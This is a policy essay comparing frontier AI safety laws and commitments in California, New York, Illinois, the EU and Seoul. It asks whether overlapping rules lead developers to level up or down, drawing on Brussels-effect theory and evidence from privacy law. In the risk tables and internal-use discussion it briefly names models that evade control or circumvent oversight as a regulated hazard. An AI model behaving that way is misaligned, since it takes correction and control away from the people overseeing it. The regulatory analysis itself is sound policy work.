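# Do overlapping frontier AI rules push developers to the strictest or the weakest standard?

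## What do the overlapping rules require, and how would we recognise convergence?

Frontier AI regulation is the body of laws and voluntary commitments aimed at the developers of the most capable AI models. A foundation model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A frontier model is a foundation model near the limit of what anyone can currently build. Capability is hard to define in a statute, so legislators use the amount of computation used in training as a stand-in. The main duty in these rules is to produce a frontier AI framework, a document in which the developer explains how it assesses and limits the risk that its models contribute to a catastrophe, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.

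Companies wrote these frameworks before any law required them, as California's legislature acknowledged in the findings that open its 2025 law, SB 53 (AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) is an unofficial copy). The legislature called frameworks an industry best practice but judged that some developers did not report consistently or fully enough. New York and Illinois have since enacted their own laws. The EU had issued a code for the same companies in July 2025, two months before California's governor signed SB 53, and an international pledge from 2024 still stands. A developer active in all these places can write one document for the most demanding rule, write as little as every rule allows, or promise different things in different places.

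### Five sources of obligation

The oldest of the five, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, is not legally binding, so a company that breaks the commitments risks only its reputation. Leading developers signed them at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to publish a safety framework, set thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable, and withhold a model if they could not bring its risks below those thresholds. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, counts twenty signatories in *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), its comparison of nine sets of rules for frontier developers.

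Governments have held two more summits in the series, in Paris in 2025 and in India in 2026, and neither appears to have added a commitment on frameworks. CSIS treats both as part of a turn from safety towards sovereignty, investment and adoption. Its comparison runs to June 2026 and includes the Seoul commitments but nothing from India. The omission is decent, though indirect, evidence that the India summit produced no new pledge on frameworks, since one would have belonged in that comparison.

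In the EU, the binding text is the AI Act of 2024. It gives providers of the largest general-purpose models four extra duties (model evaluation, risk assessment and mitigation, incident reporting, and cybersecurity) but very little detail on how to carry them out. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, released on 10 July 2025, supplies that detail. Working groups whose chairs included the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio drafted its Safety and Security chapter. Signing is optional. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), a provider may show compliance with the Act in other ways. The Act's duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and the Commission's enforcement powers began a year later. Signatories adopt a Safety and Security Framework and give it to the AI Office, the Commission's unit for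 these models. The public may see only a summary.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025), and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It has two tiers. Anyone who trains a frontier model must publish a transparency report with each release, report critical safety incidents to the state, and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A "large" frontier developer, one whose revenue together with its affiliates' exceeded $500 million in the previous calendar year, must also write, publish and follow a framework that describes ten matters listed in the statute.

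New York's RAISE Act now contains the same ten. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025 and a negotiated amendment on 27 March 2026, according to the law-firm note *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The amendment replaced the earlier text with one very close to California's (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). It takes effect on 1 January 2027 and covers models that developers build, deploy or operate at least partly in New York.

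Illinois became the third state when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. In *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) single out its yearly independent audit as the large step beyond the other two states. The law otherwise follows the same template (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement with the state from 1 January 2027, but the duties to publish a framework and commission an audit start only on 1 January 2028.

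Maximum fines differ by orders of magnitude. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois set the same ceiling for a first violation and $3 million for each later one, and both can add $1,000 a day when a large developer fails to file its disclosure statement. The AI Act lets the Commission fine a provider of a general-purpose model up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with $20 billion in revenue would therefore face a maximum of $600 million in the EU, against $1 million per violation in California. The EU fine applies to breaches of the Act, including by companies that never signed the Code. Under the state laws, a large developer commits a violation if it departs from its own framework, so promises in that document create a liability that promises made in Seoul do not.

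Most of these requirements were not yet in force when developers wrote the frameworks of 2025 and early 2026, so those documents mostly let us compare the influence of California's rules with that of the EU's. A developer that promised an Illinois-style audit in 2026 would be doing so about two years before any state could require one.

### Eight points of comparison

The California, New York and Illinois laws all cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. The EU's heavier duties begin at 10²⁵, and the AI Office can designate smaller models. The states define catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident, while the EU also counts disrupted infrastructure, violated rights and environmental harm. A developer must report a critical incident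 within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois, or within 24 hours in all three states if death or serious injury is imminent. The EU's Code allows two to 15 days, depending on the harm.

The framework documents differ on eight points. The entries below follow the statutes for the three states and rely largely on CSIS for the Code and the Seoul commitments. Model weights are the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone who copies them has the model.

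| Point | SB 53 | RAISE Act | SB 315 | The Code | Seoul commitments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk categories | Help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; cyberattacks or serious crimes by a model without human oversight; a model evading control | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | The same fields, plus societal risks such as large-scale manipulation | Severe risks, with no list |
| Thresholds fixed in advance | Describe how the developer sets and tests them | As SB 53, but "in detail" | As SB 53 | Risk tiers, and a judgement on whether the risk is acceptable | Thresholds for intolerable risk; withhold a model that stays above them |
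| Outside evaluation or audit | Describe the approach to using third parties; no duty to use any | As SB 53, but "in detail" | As SB 53, plus a yearly independent audit of compliance | Outside evaluation of the model, with two exceptions | Outside evaluation as appropriate |
| Internal use of models | Describe how the developer manages the risk; send the state summaries every three months or on a schedule the developer sets | As SB 53, but "in detail"; the state must agree to a different schedule | As SB 53; the state must agree to a different schedule | No separate item; duties run over the model's lifecycle | No separate item; assessment runs over the lifecycle |
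| Security of model weights | Describe the protection of unreleased weights | As SB 53, but "in detail" | As SB 53 | Cybersecurity measures, which the AI Act also requires | Security controls for unreleased weights |
| Who oversees | Describe internal governance | As SB 53, but "in detail" | As SB 53; the auditor also assesses whether senior staff have real authority | Allocated resources and a "healthy risk culture" | Assigned roles and resources |
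| How often updated | Review yearly; publish material changes with reasons within 30 days | As SB 53 | As SB 53 | Review at least yearly | No fixed interval |
| What is published | The framework, with redactions, and a report with each new model | As SB 53 | As SB 53, plus a redacted audit report and a summary of it | A summary; the AI Office receives the framework | The framework, without sensitive details |

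The most common word in the state columns is "describe". SB 53 requires a large developer to explain how it approaches thresholds but does not set any, and nothing in the ten items stops a developer from choosing one so high that no model reaches it. New York's version is a little tighter because the developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each matter, while California's uses only "approaches". The Code's wording is fairly loose on this point. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, drew up a sample framework annotated with the Code's requirements, and the passage it quotes calls for a "high-level description" of processes and measures. The Code does go further in substance than the states, since signatories undertake to keep systemic risks at an acceptable level, though the developer makes the first judgement of what is acceptable.

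The strictest regime differs from row to row. The EU is strictest on risk categories, because it adds large-scale manipulation and threats to fundamental rights to the weapons, cyber and loss-of-control risks that the states share. The EU also reaches more models. Citing May 2026 estimates by the research group Epoch AI, CSIS counts three models above 10²⁶ operations and around fifteen between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶, which would leave only OpenAI and xAI under the state framework duty. That almost certainly understates the reach of the state laws. Outside estimates of training compute are rough, the statutes count every later round of training on top of the original run, and Anthropic, which has no model among CSIS's three, has published a framework for SB 53 anyway. The EU still reaches more models, but the gap is probably smaller than eighteen to three.

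Outside scrutiny is harder to rank, because the Code and Illinois require different things under similar names. Under the Code, outside evaluators test the model, though a developer can skip this step if the model resembles one that already counts as safe or if it cannot find qualified evaluators. In Illinois, an auditor checks the company. The auditor must have access to everything reasonably necessary, including unredacted versions of published documents, and neither side may hold a financial interest in the other. The audit report must state whether the developer substantially complied with the framework and reporting duties, explain any material deviations, and assess internal controls. The developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy within 30 days of receiving it. A company with a dangerous model could get a clean audit by following its own weak framework, and a model could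 pass every outside test even if its developer ignored much of its own framework. To meet the strictest standard for outside scrutiny, a developer would therefore need both model testing and a company audit.

On publication, by contrast, the American states demand more than the EU. A large developer must publish its whole framework on its website. It may redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but it must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years. The states also demand more on internal use. Developers often run their strongest models inside the company for months before release, and all three state laws treat this as a separate hazard. They refer specifically to models that circumvent oversight, and they require regular summaries to a state agency. California lets the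 developer set a different timetable for these summaries if it is reasonable, while New York and Illinois require the agency's agreement.

The Seoul commitments are the weakest instrument in legal terms, but they go further than any of the state laws in one respect, because their signatories pledged to withhold a model whose risks they cannot mitigate. No enacted state law contains such a duty. An early version of the RAISE Act did, but it was dropped before the final text. California has the strongest remedies for whistleblowers, which fall outside the eight points. A successful plaintiff can recover attorney's fees, and once an employee shows that a protected disclosure contributed to a reprisal, the burden of proof shifts to the company. The RAISE Act has no whistleblower section.

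CSIS compared a broader set of frameworks and reached a compatible conclusion, that they agree on how to govern a model but disagree on what to govern. Its nine frameworks are SB 53, the RAISE Act, SB 315, pending bills in Michigan and Massachusetts, California's vetoed SB 1047, the Code, the Seoul commitments, and a model law that Anthropic proposed in 2025. All nine include a safety framework, its publication, risk assessment and risk mitigation. They differ on who carries the duties, which models and risks count, and how bad an outcome must be.

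That is a fair summary of the texts, but only three of the nine, the state laws, are enacted statutes. The Code is a voluntary way to comply with a statute, and the rest are pledges, proposals, or failed or pending bills, so the evidence of consensus among binding rules comes from far fewer texts. CSIS also gets some details wrong. For instance, it groups Illinois with California's 15-day reporting deadline, although the enacted Illinois law gives 72 hours.

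A developer can't reach the strictest standard by following one jurisdiction's rules worldwide. It would have to combine the EU's risk list and model evaluations with the Illinois audit, the states' publication and internal-use duties, and the Seoul pledge to withhold. Complying in one place also doesn't excuse a developer from the rules elsewhere. Under all three state laws, the duties add to those under other laws. A developer can meet certain state duties, mainly incident reporting, by following an equivalent federal standard, but this option covers only federal rules. A framework that satisfies the EU's AI Office therefore doesn't automatically count as compliance with California's law, though the same document could in principle satisfy both.

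### Telling levelling up from levelling down

Levelling up means that a developer's framework adopts the most demanding version of each point found in any of the rules and applies it everywhere. Levelling down means that developers converge on the minimum acceptable under all the rules. A carve-out is a promise that applies only in a named jurisdiction, such as a commitment to assess manipulation risks only for models on the EU market. A mixture, with some points levelled up and others not, is perhaps the most likely result because the strict requirements are scattered across the rules.

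Levelling down needs more care than the other terms. If every rule applied to the same document and each set a hard minimum, the least that all of them accept would be the strictest minimum on every point, and levelling down would be the same thing as levelling up. The two come apart for two reasons. Many of the duties are duties to describe, and a vague description may pass everywhere. And a strict duty may apply only to models or activities in one place, which leaves the developer free to do less elsewhere. Levelling down is also easier to see against a baseline. A company that had a detailed voluntary policy in 2024 and a vaguer framework in 2026 has gone down, even if the new text complies with every law. (Why a company might do that, and why another might prefer one high standard worldwide, are questions about incentives, and the texts of the rules do not settle them.)

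To make documents comparable, each of the eight points can receive one of three codes.

- *Promised everywhere*: the developer commits to something that an outsider could in principle check, and no jurisdiction limits it.
- *Promised only in a named jurisdiction*: the commitment is equally concrete, but the text confines it to, say, the EU or California.
- *Mentioned without content*: the document raises the point but commits the developer to nothing definite.

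These invented statements about outside evaluation show how the coding works. "Independent testers will examine every new frontier model before release" counts as promised everywhere. "For models on the EU market, independent testers will examine..." counts as promised in a named jurisdiction. "We may engage external experts where appropriate" counts as a mention without content. A document that doesn't mention a point gets no code for it.

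Some cases are hard to classify. "We will comply with applicable EU law" names a jurisdiction but commits the company only to what the law already requires, so it counts as an empty mention. A document whose cover page ties it to SB 53 may still describe a single process for all the company's frontier models. Because a model is usually the same in every jurisdiction, that process counts as a commitment everywhere unless the document limits its scope.

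A high count of "promised everywhere" shows levelling up only if the promises also match the strictest entry in their rows of the table. On some rows, a match is nearly automatic. Every rule with a fixed interval calls for review at least once a year, so any theory of how developers behave would predict a worldwide promise of annual review. Weight security is almost as uninformative. The theories can be tested where the rules differ: manipulation and other societal risks, outside evaluation and audit, internal use, and how much the public gets to read. If a company assesses manipulation for all its models, including those it does not offer in Europe, the EU's rule has probably affected its practice elsewhere, unless the company was already doing so before the Code existed.

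All of this concerns documents, but laws and conduct can also converge. Laws converge when legislatures copy from one another, as New York did when it replaced its own text with something close to California's. Documents converge when a company writes one text for several rules, or when rival companies' texts come to look alike. Conduct is what developers do, such as which tests they run, which releases they delay and how well they guard model weights. Any of the three can converge without the others. For example, two states can enact identical text and receive documents with no substance, and a company can publish an excellent framework and ignore it.

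The signatories of the Seoul commitments all accepted the same text, yet a tracker cited by CSIS gave Anthropic a B– for its performance on them and other leading developers a C or worse. The group behind the tracker sets its own criteria, so the exact grades deserve only modest weight, but the spread would be hard to explain if the developers all behaved alike. Developers can also do more than the law requires. In April 2026 Anthropic declined to release its Mythos model publicly because of the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities, and gave access only to vetted organisations. CSIS points out that no authority could have compelled that decision.

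Conduct is the hardest of the three to observe from outside. From 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised summaries of incident reports. New York's new office will do something similar from 2028 and Illinois from 2029, but aggregated figures will not show which company kept which promise. Illinois's audit duty begins in 2028, and the redacted reports due after that should show whether a named developer followed its own framework. They would be the first reports of this kind that a state law requires developers to publish.

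## Why might a developer follow the strictest rule everywhere?

The idea that one strict government can raise standards far beyond its borders comes from American rules on car emissions. Los Angeles had terrible air in the 1970s, California regulated exhaust fumes more strictly than the rest of the country, and other jurisdictions later moved towards its standards. David Vogel, a retired Berkeley professor, named this the California effect. In an interview for an NPR economics podcast (Ma and Woods, 2022), he gave car emissions as the main example and also mentioned energy-saving appliances, labels on hazardous materials and building codes.

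As the legal scholar Jens Frankenreiter points out in *Cost-Based California Effects* (2022), Vogel's 1995 book *Trading Up* described companies that had to meet a high standard in one place and then lobbied for similar rules in others. Vogel did not claim that carmakers changed the cars they sold in states without strict rules. People often retell his account that way, saying carmakers found it cheaper to build every car to California's standard than to run two production lines.

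Later evidence on cars fits Vogel's version. Neumayer and Perkins (2012) found that developing countries whose car industries export to places with strict emission standards tend to have stricter standards at home. This finding is about laws, and because it is an association, it can't show that the exports caused them. The founding example is therefore much better evidence for a de jure effect, where governments copy a rule, than for a de facto effect, where companies voluntarily follow it everywhere.

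Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia, argued in *The Brussels Effect* (2012) that the EU exports its rules without needing treaties or other governments' cooperation. Her argument centers on the de facto effect, in which global companies adapt to EU rules because few are willing to give up European consumers, and many then apply those rules in other markets to avoid dealing with several regimes at once.

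Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, an interview about her later book on the subject, gives five conditions, all of which a jurisdiction has to meet. It needs a large consumer market, regulators with enough expertise and power to turn that market into influence, and the political will to write strict rules. Those rules must target something that can't move away, such as Europe's consumers, rather than capital, which can leave for another country if regulation becomes a burden. Finally, companies must find it impossible or unprofitable to behave differently in each market. Bradford calls this last condition non-divisibility and says it "does the most analytical work in the theory".

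Market size, regulatory capacity and political will are facts about the jurisdiction, so they barely change from one AI duty to the next. The EU has the same 450 million consumers whether a rule concerns weapons tests or chatbot labels. Divisibility, meaning how easily a company can comply in one market alone, does change from duty to duty, so it explains why the same company might follow one EU rule worldwide and another only in Europe.

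Bradford distinguishes several sources of non-divisibility. It can be legal, since two companies can't complete a global merger in one country while another blocks it. It can be technical, when a service is too entangled to separate by region, or economic, when a company could make two versions but would lose economies of scale. Reputation can have the same effect, since some companies would rather not tell American customers that they get less protection than Europeans.

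### One version or two

Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, split the company's choice into two decisions. The company first decides whether the market with the strict rule is still worth serving. If it stays, it decides whether to sell the compliant product everywhere or to practice what they call differentiation, keeping a non-compliant version for other places.

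Suppose, using invented numbers, that a firm sells one model worldwide and a new EU rule costs it $40 million a year to obey inside the EU. Obeying the rule elsewhere, where no law requires it, would cost another $25 million. Keeping a second, laxer version for the rest of the world would cost $60 million in duplicated engineering and support. One strict version costs $65 million and two versions cost $100 million, so the firm applies the EU rule everywhere. If its engineers then find a way to run the second version for $10 million, two versions cost only $50 million, so the firm switches to two and customers outside the EU lose the rule's protection.

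The $40 million is part of every total, so it doesn't affect which option is cheapest. A developer may therefore apply even a very expensive rule worldwide, or follow a very cheap one only in Europe. The $40 million matters only when the firm decides whether to stay in the EU. The firm leaves if it earns less there than the $65 million its cheapest option costs.

Let D be the cost of keeping a second version, E the extra cost of obeying the rule where no law requires it, and G what the firm gains there by obeying it, such as customers' trust. The firm adopts the strict rule everywhere when D + G is greater than E. The table applies this to three kinds of duty, again with invented figures and G set at zero.

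| Duty in the EU | E: extra cost of obeying it elsewhere | D: cost of a second version | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test a model before release | Nothing, because one set of tests covers the model | $200 million to train a separate model | Spreads |
| Switch off a feature | $120 million in lost sales | $5 million for a regional setting | Stays local |
| Report to a regulator | $1 million for reports that nobody asked for | Close to nothing | Stays local |

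Test results apply to a model wherever people use it, so a firm that tests a model for Europe has also tested it for Americans, unless it builds them a different one. But the firm can limit a requirement to test before release to Europe by launching there later. If the tests take four weeks and the firm earns $10 million a week outside Europe, delaying the launch outside Europe too would cost it $40 million, while delaying only the European launch might cost $5 million. If it delays only in Europe, everyone eventually gets a tested model, but only Europeans are sure to get one that was tested before release.

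The firm restricts the feature only where it must because the restriction costs sales in every market where it applies, and software can turn the feature off by country. That choice depends on which stage of development the rule affects. If the firm could comply only by training the model differently from the start, a second version would require a second training run. D would rise from $5 million to $200 million, above the $120 million in lost sales, and the firm would apply the restriction everywhere. Siegmann and Anderljung call this early forking and consider it one of the main reasons a second version might be expensive.

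An incident report goes to a particular regulator, but a developer needs one system for noticing incidents because a serious one can begin with a user anywhere. A developer that has the facts in time for New York's short deadline also has them in time for California's longer one, though it could still wait until California's deadline to report there.

Like testing, most of the duties in the frontier rules are hard to divide by jurisdiction. A developer has one set of model weights to protect, one chain of command, and one group of staff who use unreleased models internally. An audit covers the whole company, and a framework published online to comply with California's rules can also be read in Paris. Societal risks such as manipulation are a mixed case because a developer can assess a model for them once, but may be able to act on the findings with a setting that applies only in Europe.

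All of this concerns what developers do. What they promise is much easier to vary by jurisdiction, because a carve-out takes only one sentence. A developer could run the EU's tests on every model it makes and still promise them only for models on the EU market. It has a reason to do so, since the state laws penalise developers that depart from their own frameworks. The cost argument therefore gives fairly good grounds to expect uniform testing but weak grounds to expect uniform documents.

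### The forecast for the AI Act

Siegmann and Anderljung published their forecast in August 2022, before ChatGPT, using the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act. The draft's heaviest duties fell on "high-risk" systems, such as AI in medical devices or hiring, which made up an estimated 5 to 15 percent of the EU's AI market. The Commission estimated the added cost at 6 to 10 percent of the investment in developing such a system, assuming no developer already complied. A study it commissioned estimated up to 17 percent.

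They expected the de facto effect to reach only parts of the Act. The duties they thought most likely to spread were those that have low costs per market (a low E in the invented example), make a product look better to customers (a high G) or require early forking (a high D). They named risk management, record-keeping, transparency, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. They thought the effect most likely for medical devices and for some worker-management, legal technology and biometric systems, and less likely for credit scoring and government uses, whose markets tend to be regional.

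They expected the Act's outright bans to stay in Europe, mainly because a banned product has no compliant version to sell elsewhere. The duty to tell people that they are talking to a machine could spread or stay in Europe, since extending it worldwide and limiting it to Europe both cost little. They thought it would probably have only a weak effect elsewhere unless customers came to see the notice as a sign of quality.

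The draft AI Act had no special duties for foundation models. Siegmann and Anderljung thought such models might see a de facto effect anyway, because their developers would want products built on them to meet EU requirements by default. They also anticipated that legislators might add duties for the models themselves, as the final Act did. Their reasoning therefore covers frontier developers, but they could not assess the specific duties those developers now face.

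The Center for AI Policy's *The EU AI Act and Brussels Effect* (2024), written after the Act's text was final, concluded that large American companies would probably stay in the EU and broadly comply with the Act in their American operations too. This is still a forecast, made a year before the Code came out. The de jure half of the 2022 forecast has had a poor start outside the United States. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* found that, apart from Peru, only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks.

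### Doubts about the theory

In *The EU AI Act will have global impact* (2022), Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution accepted Bradford's logic but doubted that it covered much of AI. He thought it would hold for machinery and medical devices, because every variation in a factory's production line costs money. He also expected it to hold for global platforms such as LinkedIn, where one model learns from the whole network and nobody can cleanly separate the European part.

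Vendors of software for screening job applicants often build separate models for separate clients, regions and languages, so Engler expected them to follow the EU rules for their EU models and only some of those rules elsewhere. They might keep activity logs everywhere, because logging costs little once the code is written. Outside the EU, they would probably drop human oversight and active quality management, which cost money for each system. Engler was more optimistic than Siegmann and Anderljung about notices on website chatbots, which he expected to become universal. He thought phone apps might differ because companies already make them country by country.

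A frontier model partly fits each side of Engler's distinction. Like LinkedIn, the weights are a single object that serves everybody, and the developer trains them once. The filters, settings and features around the weights are ordinary software that a company can vary by country. The distinction therefore supports a de facto effect for testing and security but counts against one for restrictions on products.

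Crum (2025) raises a more fundamental objection in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*. He contrasts Bradford's theory with experimentalist governance, in which no jurisdiction sets the rule for the others. Regulators face the same uncertain problem, try different solutions, watch one another and copy selectively. Crum thinks this describes AI regulation better, for two reasons. He considers AI applications "far from non-divisible", because providers can easily adapt them to different markets and users can swap one model for another. He also finds the AI Act mostly procedural, since it requires companies to assess, document and justify what they do but leaves the standards for later.

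Crum's point about divisibility is weaker for frontier developers than for AI in general. He has in mind a fragmented market of applications, many embedded in cars or medical equipment, whereas the frontier rules target a handful of companies that each sell the same model in many countries. His point about procedure is a stronger objection. If a duty is open-ended, a company can apply it worldwide at almost no cost, and its worldwide compliance is then weak evidence of safety. Companies can also influence the rules. The Act relies on codes that officials write with AI companies and outside experts, so a developer that follows EU rules everywhere may partly be following its own earlier practice.

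The legal scholar Graham Greenleaf, in *EU AI Act* (2024), objects that people use the term "Brussels effect" too loosely. He separates four effects: EU law itself applies to foreign companies, foreign legislatures copy it, companies adopt it voluntarily (he gives Anthropic as an example), and international agreements or standards absorb it. Only voluntary adoption by companies is Bradford's de facto effect.

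Uniform behaviour is evidence of a de facto effect only where no law requires it. This matters for frontier AI because several of the rules already apply outside the jurisdictions that passed them. New York's law covers a model that a developer operates even partly in New York. A San Francisco company that writes one framework for all its models may simply be obeying California law.

Enforcement is another weak spot, because regulatory capacity is one of Bradford's conditions. According to AI World's *Notable AI Research Papers* (2026), Czerniawski found in a 2024 paper that authorities have persistently struggled to enforce the EU's privacy law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), outside the member states, and expects similar trouble with the AI Act. A company that doubts regulators will punish it has less reason to comply even in Europe, let alone elsewhere.

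### Do companies keep one safety practice for every state?

Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* applies the theory to SB 53. It argues that the law in effect sets a national standard because most major AI companies operate in California. On this view, a company will probably keep one set of safety practices for the whole country, as companies supposedly did with privacy after the California Consumer Privacy Act. The article is unreliable on some details (it says no current model passes 10²⁶ operations, while CSIS counts three), but others make the same claim about safety practices, and it should be tested properly.

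The comparison with privacy law is the weakest part of this argument, because research on how companies responded to the GDPR gives it little support. Frankenreiter collected the privacy policies of 693 websites every week from November 2017 to October 2019, before and after the GDPR took effect in May 2018. He compared the versions by computer and coded a sample by hand. Many American services changed their policies, but only a small minority adopted GDPR-compliant terms for everyone. Most of the services that brought their policies into line with the GDPR took steps to limit at least some of the new protections to Europeans.

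Google and Facebook did extend their changes worldwide, and people often cite them as proof of the Brussels effect. Frankenreiter, writing for ProMarket, calls them "outliers, not the norm", but they are relevant here because Google and Facebook's parent, Meta, also develop AI. Frankenreiter's results suggest that the cost of treating customers differently was not the main reason some firms went global. If the reason was reputation, a company could reverse its decision more easily than if it had to rebuild its systems.

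His data cover only what companies wrote, because outsiders can seldom observe how companies handle data. That is a serious gap in evidence about conduct, but almost an advantage for a comparison with safety frameworks, which are also documents.

There is similar evidence from inside the United States. Senator Ron Wyden (2026) wrote to the attorneys general of ten states about Global Privacy Control, a browser signal that tells websites not to sell or share the user's data. At least fifteen states let consumers opt out this way, according to a Congressional Research Service memo attached to the letter. Some of America's largest companies honour the signal from every visitor. Others guess each visitor's location from their internet address and honour the signal only for people who seem to be in a state that requires it.

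Wyden's letter also shows how easy it has become to run a second version. Many websites hire an outside service to manage privacy choices. Three of these services told his office that they honour the signal from everyone. Many others will ignore it in some locations if the customer configures them that way, and one of these, Ketch, honours it by default for the states that require it. In terms of the example, D is now very small, because the website only has to change a setting. Wyden is campaigning on the issue and doesn't say how many websites do this, so the letter shows that the practice exists but not how common it is. This still undermines the Brookings analogy as a general rule, since some companies do maintain different privacy practices in different states.

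The conclusion about AI safety could still be right. A website can treat a Texan and a Californian differently because it decides separately for each visitor, whereas a developer tests a model and secures its weights once for both. The Brookings claim is plausible for testing, weight security and internal governance, but much less so for safeguards in the product, which software can vary by location just as it varies privacy settings.

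If a developer behaves the same way in California and New York, that doesn't show it follows the strictest rule everywhere, because the two laws are nearly identical and it is just obeying both. The better test is how it behaves in states with no frontier law, and where the California, New York and Illinois laws differ, chiefly on incident deadlines and, from 2028, the Illinois audit.

A developer would refute the claim if it ran a test, safeguard or security measure for the models it offers in California but skipped it for those it offers only elsewhere. Researchers could look for differences in safeguards by sending the same dangerous requests to a chatbot from internet addresses in different states and comparing the refusals. *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time* (2024) used a similar method, automatically checking over time and from several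 states whether websites showed the opt-out link that California requires. Tests and security are harder to see from outside, so evidence about them would have to come from audit reports, regulators or employees.

A carve-out in a published framework would not refute the claim, because it limits only what the developer promises, and the developer may still do the same thing everywhere. Uniform practice would not be enough to confirm the claim either. Brookings notes that SB 53 largely codifies what the major companies already claimed to do, and a company that tested every model in 2024 and still does so in 2026 has not changed its practice in response to a rule. Frankenreiter's before-and-after design deals with this problem. Persuasive evidence would be a developer that started doing something after one jurisdiction required it, and did it for models that the rule does not cover.

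## Why might overlapping rules lead to weaker commitments?

The penalties for departing from a published framework give a developer a reason to limit its promises to one jurisdiction, but they can also lead it to promise less everywhere. A company that promises less may still do the work it had promised or may cut that too, and someone who reads only the framework can't tell which.

### A framework with no minimum content

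Because SB 53 requires a developer only to describe its approach, a less demanding framework also reduces the developer's other duties. According to AGORA's copy of the law, a large developer must publish summaries with each new model of the risk assessments it conducted under its framework, their results, the extent of any outside involvement, and the other steps it took to follow the framework. A developer whose framework calls for two short tests has to publish a summary of those tests. It must also send the state a summary of "any assessment" of the risks from internal use, but the law doesn't specify how many assessments it must do or how thorough they must be.

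California rejected a stricter option in 2024, when Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047. Legislators then left several provisions out of SB 53, including safety procedures before training, yearly outside audits, a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, and the ability to shut a model down completely, according to the law firm ZwillGen's *California SB 53 and Other Developing AI Legislation* (2025). In *Governing Frontier AI*, Tran (2025) describes the result as a pragmatic compromise that makes companies accountable without prescribing what they do.

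In November 2025 the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued that this compromise would make a poor federal law. Its main complaint is that SB 53 doesn't require a developer's safety measures to be sufficient. ARI claims that nothing in the law stops a company from writing, in effect, that it does almost nothing about these risks because it doesn't think they matter. ARI also points out that the state has no systematic way to check compliance and must rely on press reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. And SB 53 itself doesn't require a developer to reduce a substantial catastrophic risk it finds in a model it has already released. ARI preferred the RAISE Act as New York's legislature first passed it. That version required reasonable safeguards and banned the release of models that pose unreasonable risks, but New York later dropped that approach.

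ARI's example of a company that does nothing is exaggerated. SB 53 defines a framework as documented "protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks", so the attorney general could argue that a page announcing inaction isn't a framework. A developer must also carry out what its framework describes, including any mitigation it promises. But the definition doesn't exclude a framework whose protocols are real but weak, which is the case worth worrying about.

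Transparency rules that set no minimum standard are usually defended as flexible. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can. The speed of change is a good reason not to write a particular test or score into a statute, but a weaker reason to have no minimum at all, because a general standard can adapt as the technology changes. New York's original duty of reasonable care would have done so, and the EU's Code requires a "state-of-the-art" framework. The drawback of such a standard is uncertainty, since a company learns what counts as reasonable only when a regulator or a court disagrees with it.

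### Liability for one's own words

SB 53 penalises a large developer for failing to follow its framework and, separately, for making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or its own compliance. The ban on misleading statements has an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The text has no equivalent protection for a company that breaks its framework by honest mistake, though the size of the penalty depends on the violation's severity.

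If a company promises that outside experts will test every new model, and its only qualified testers drop out a week before a launch, it has to delay the launch, amend its framework or break the law. A company that promised only to "consider" outside testing can launch on time, even if it has done just as much outside testing as the first company in every previous year.

A specific promise can also be risky because it is stricter than the local rule. If a company promises in its framework to report every critical incident within New York's 72-hour deadline, a report to California on the fifth day would meet that state's 15-day deadline but break the company's own framework. The company could avoid this risk by promising only to report incidents within the deadlines that apply.

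SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million per violation seems too small to reshape a safety policy. It is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company at the $500 million threshold, and 0.005 percent for one with $20 billion. However, SB 53 doesn't explain how to count violations, and a company might reasonably fear a state lawsuit over broken safety promises more than the fine itself. Some legal advice also favors more detailed commitments. ZwillGen warns that misleading statements may now bring civil liability, but it also tells companies that they may have to add detail to their existing protocols to be as specific as SB 53 requires.

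Liability discourages some promises more than others. A company takes on little legal risk by promising something it already does and is sure to keep doing. Companies are most likely to drop aspirational promises, which they meant when they wrote them but might not be able to keep. Dropping these could leave a shorter framework that readers have more reason to believe, so cutting promises isn't always bad.

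### How easily can a company take a promise back?

ARI also objects that a company can discard a commitment simply by publishing an updated policy. But under SB 53, a large developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, and a dishonest justification could count as a misleading statement.

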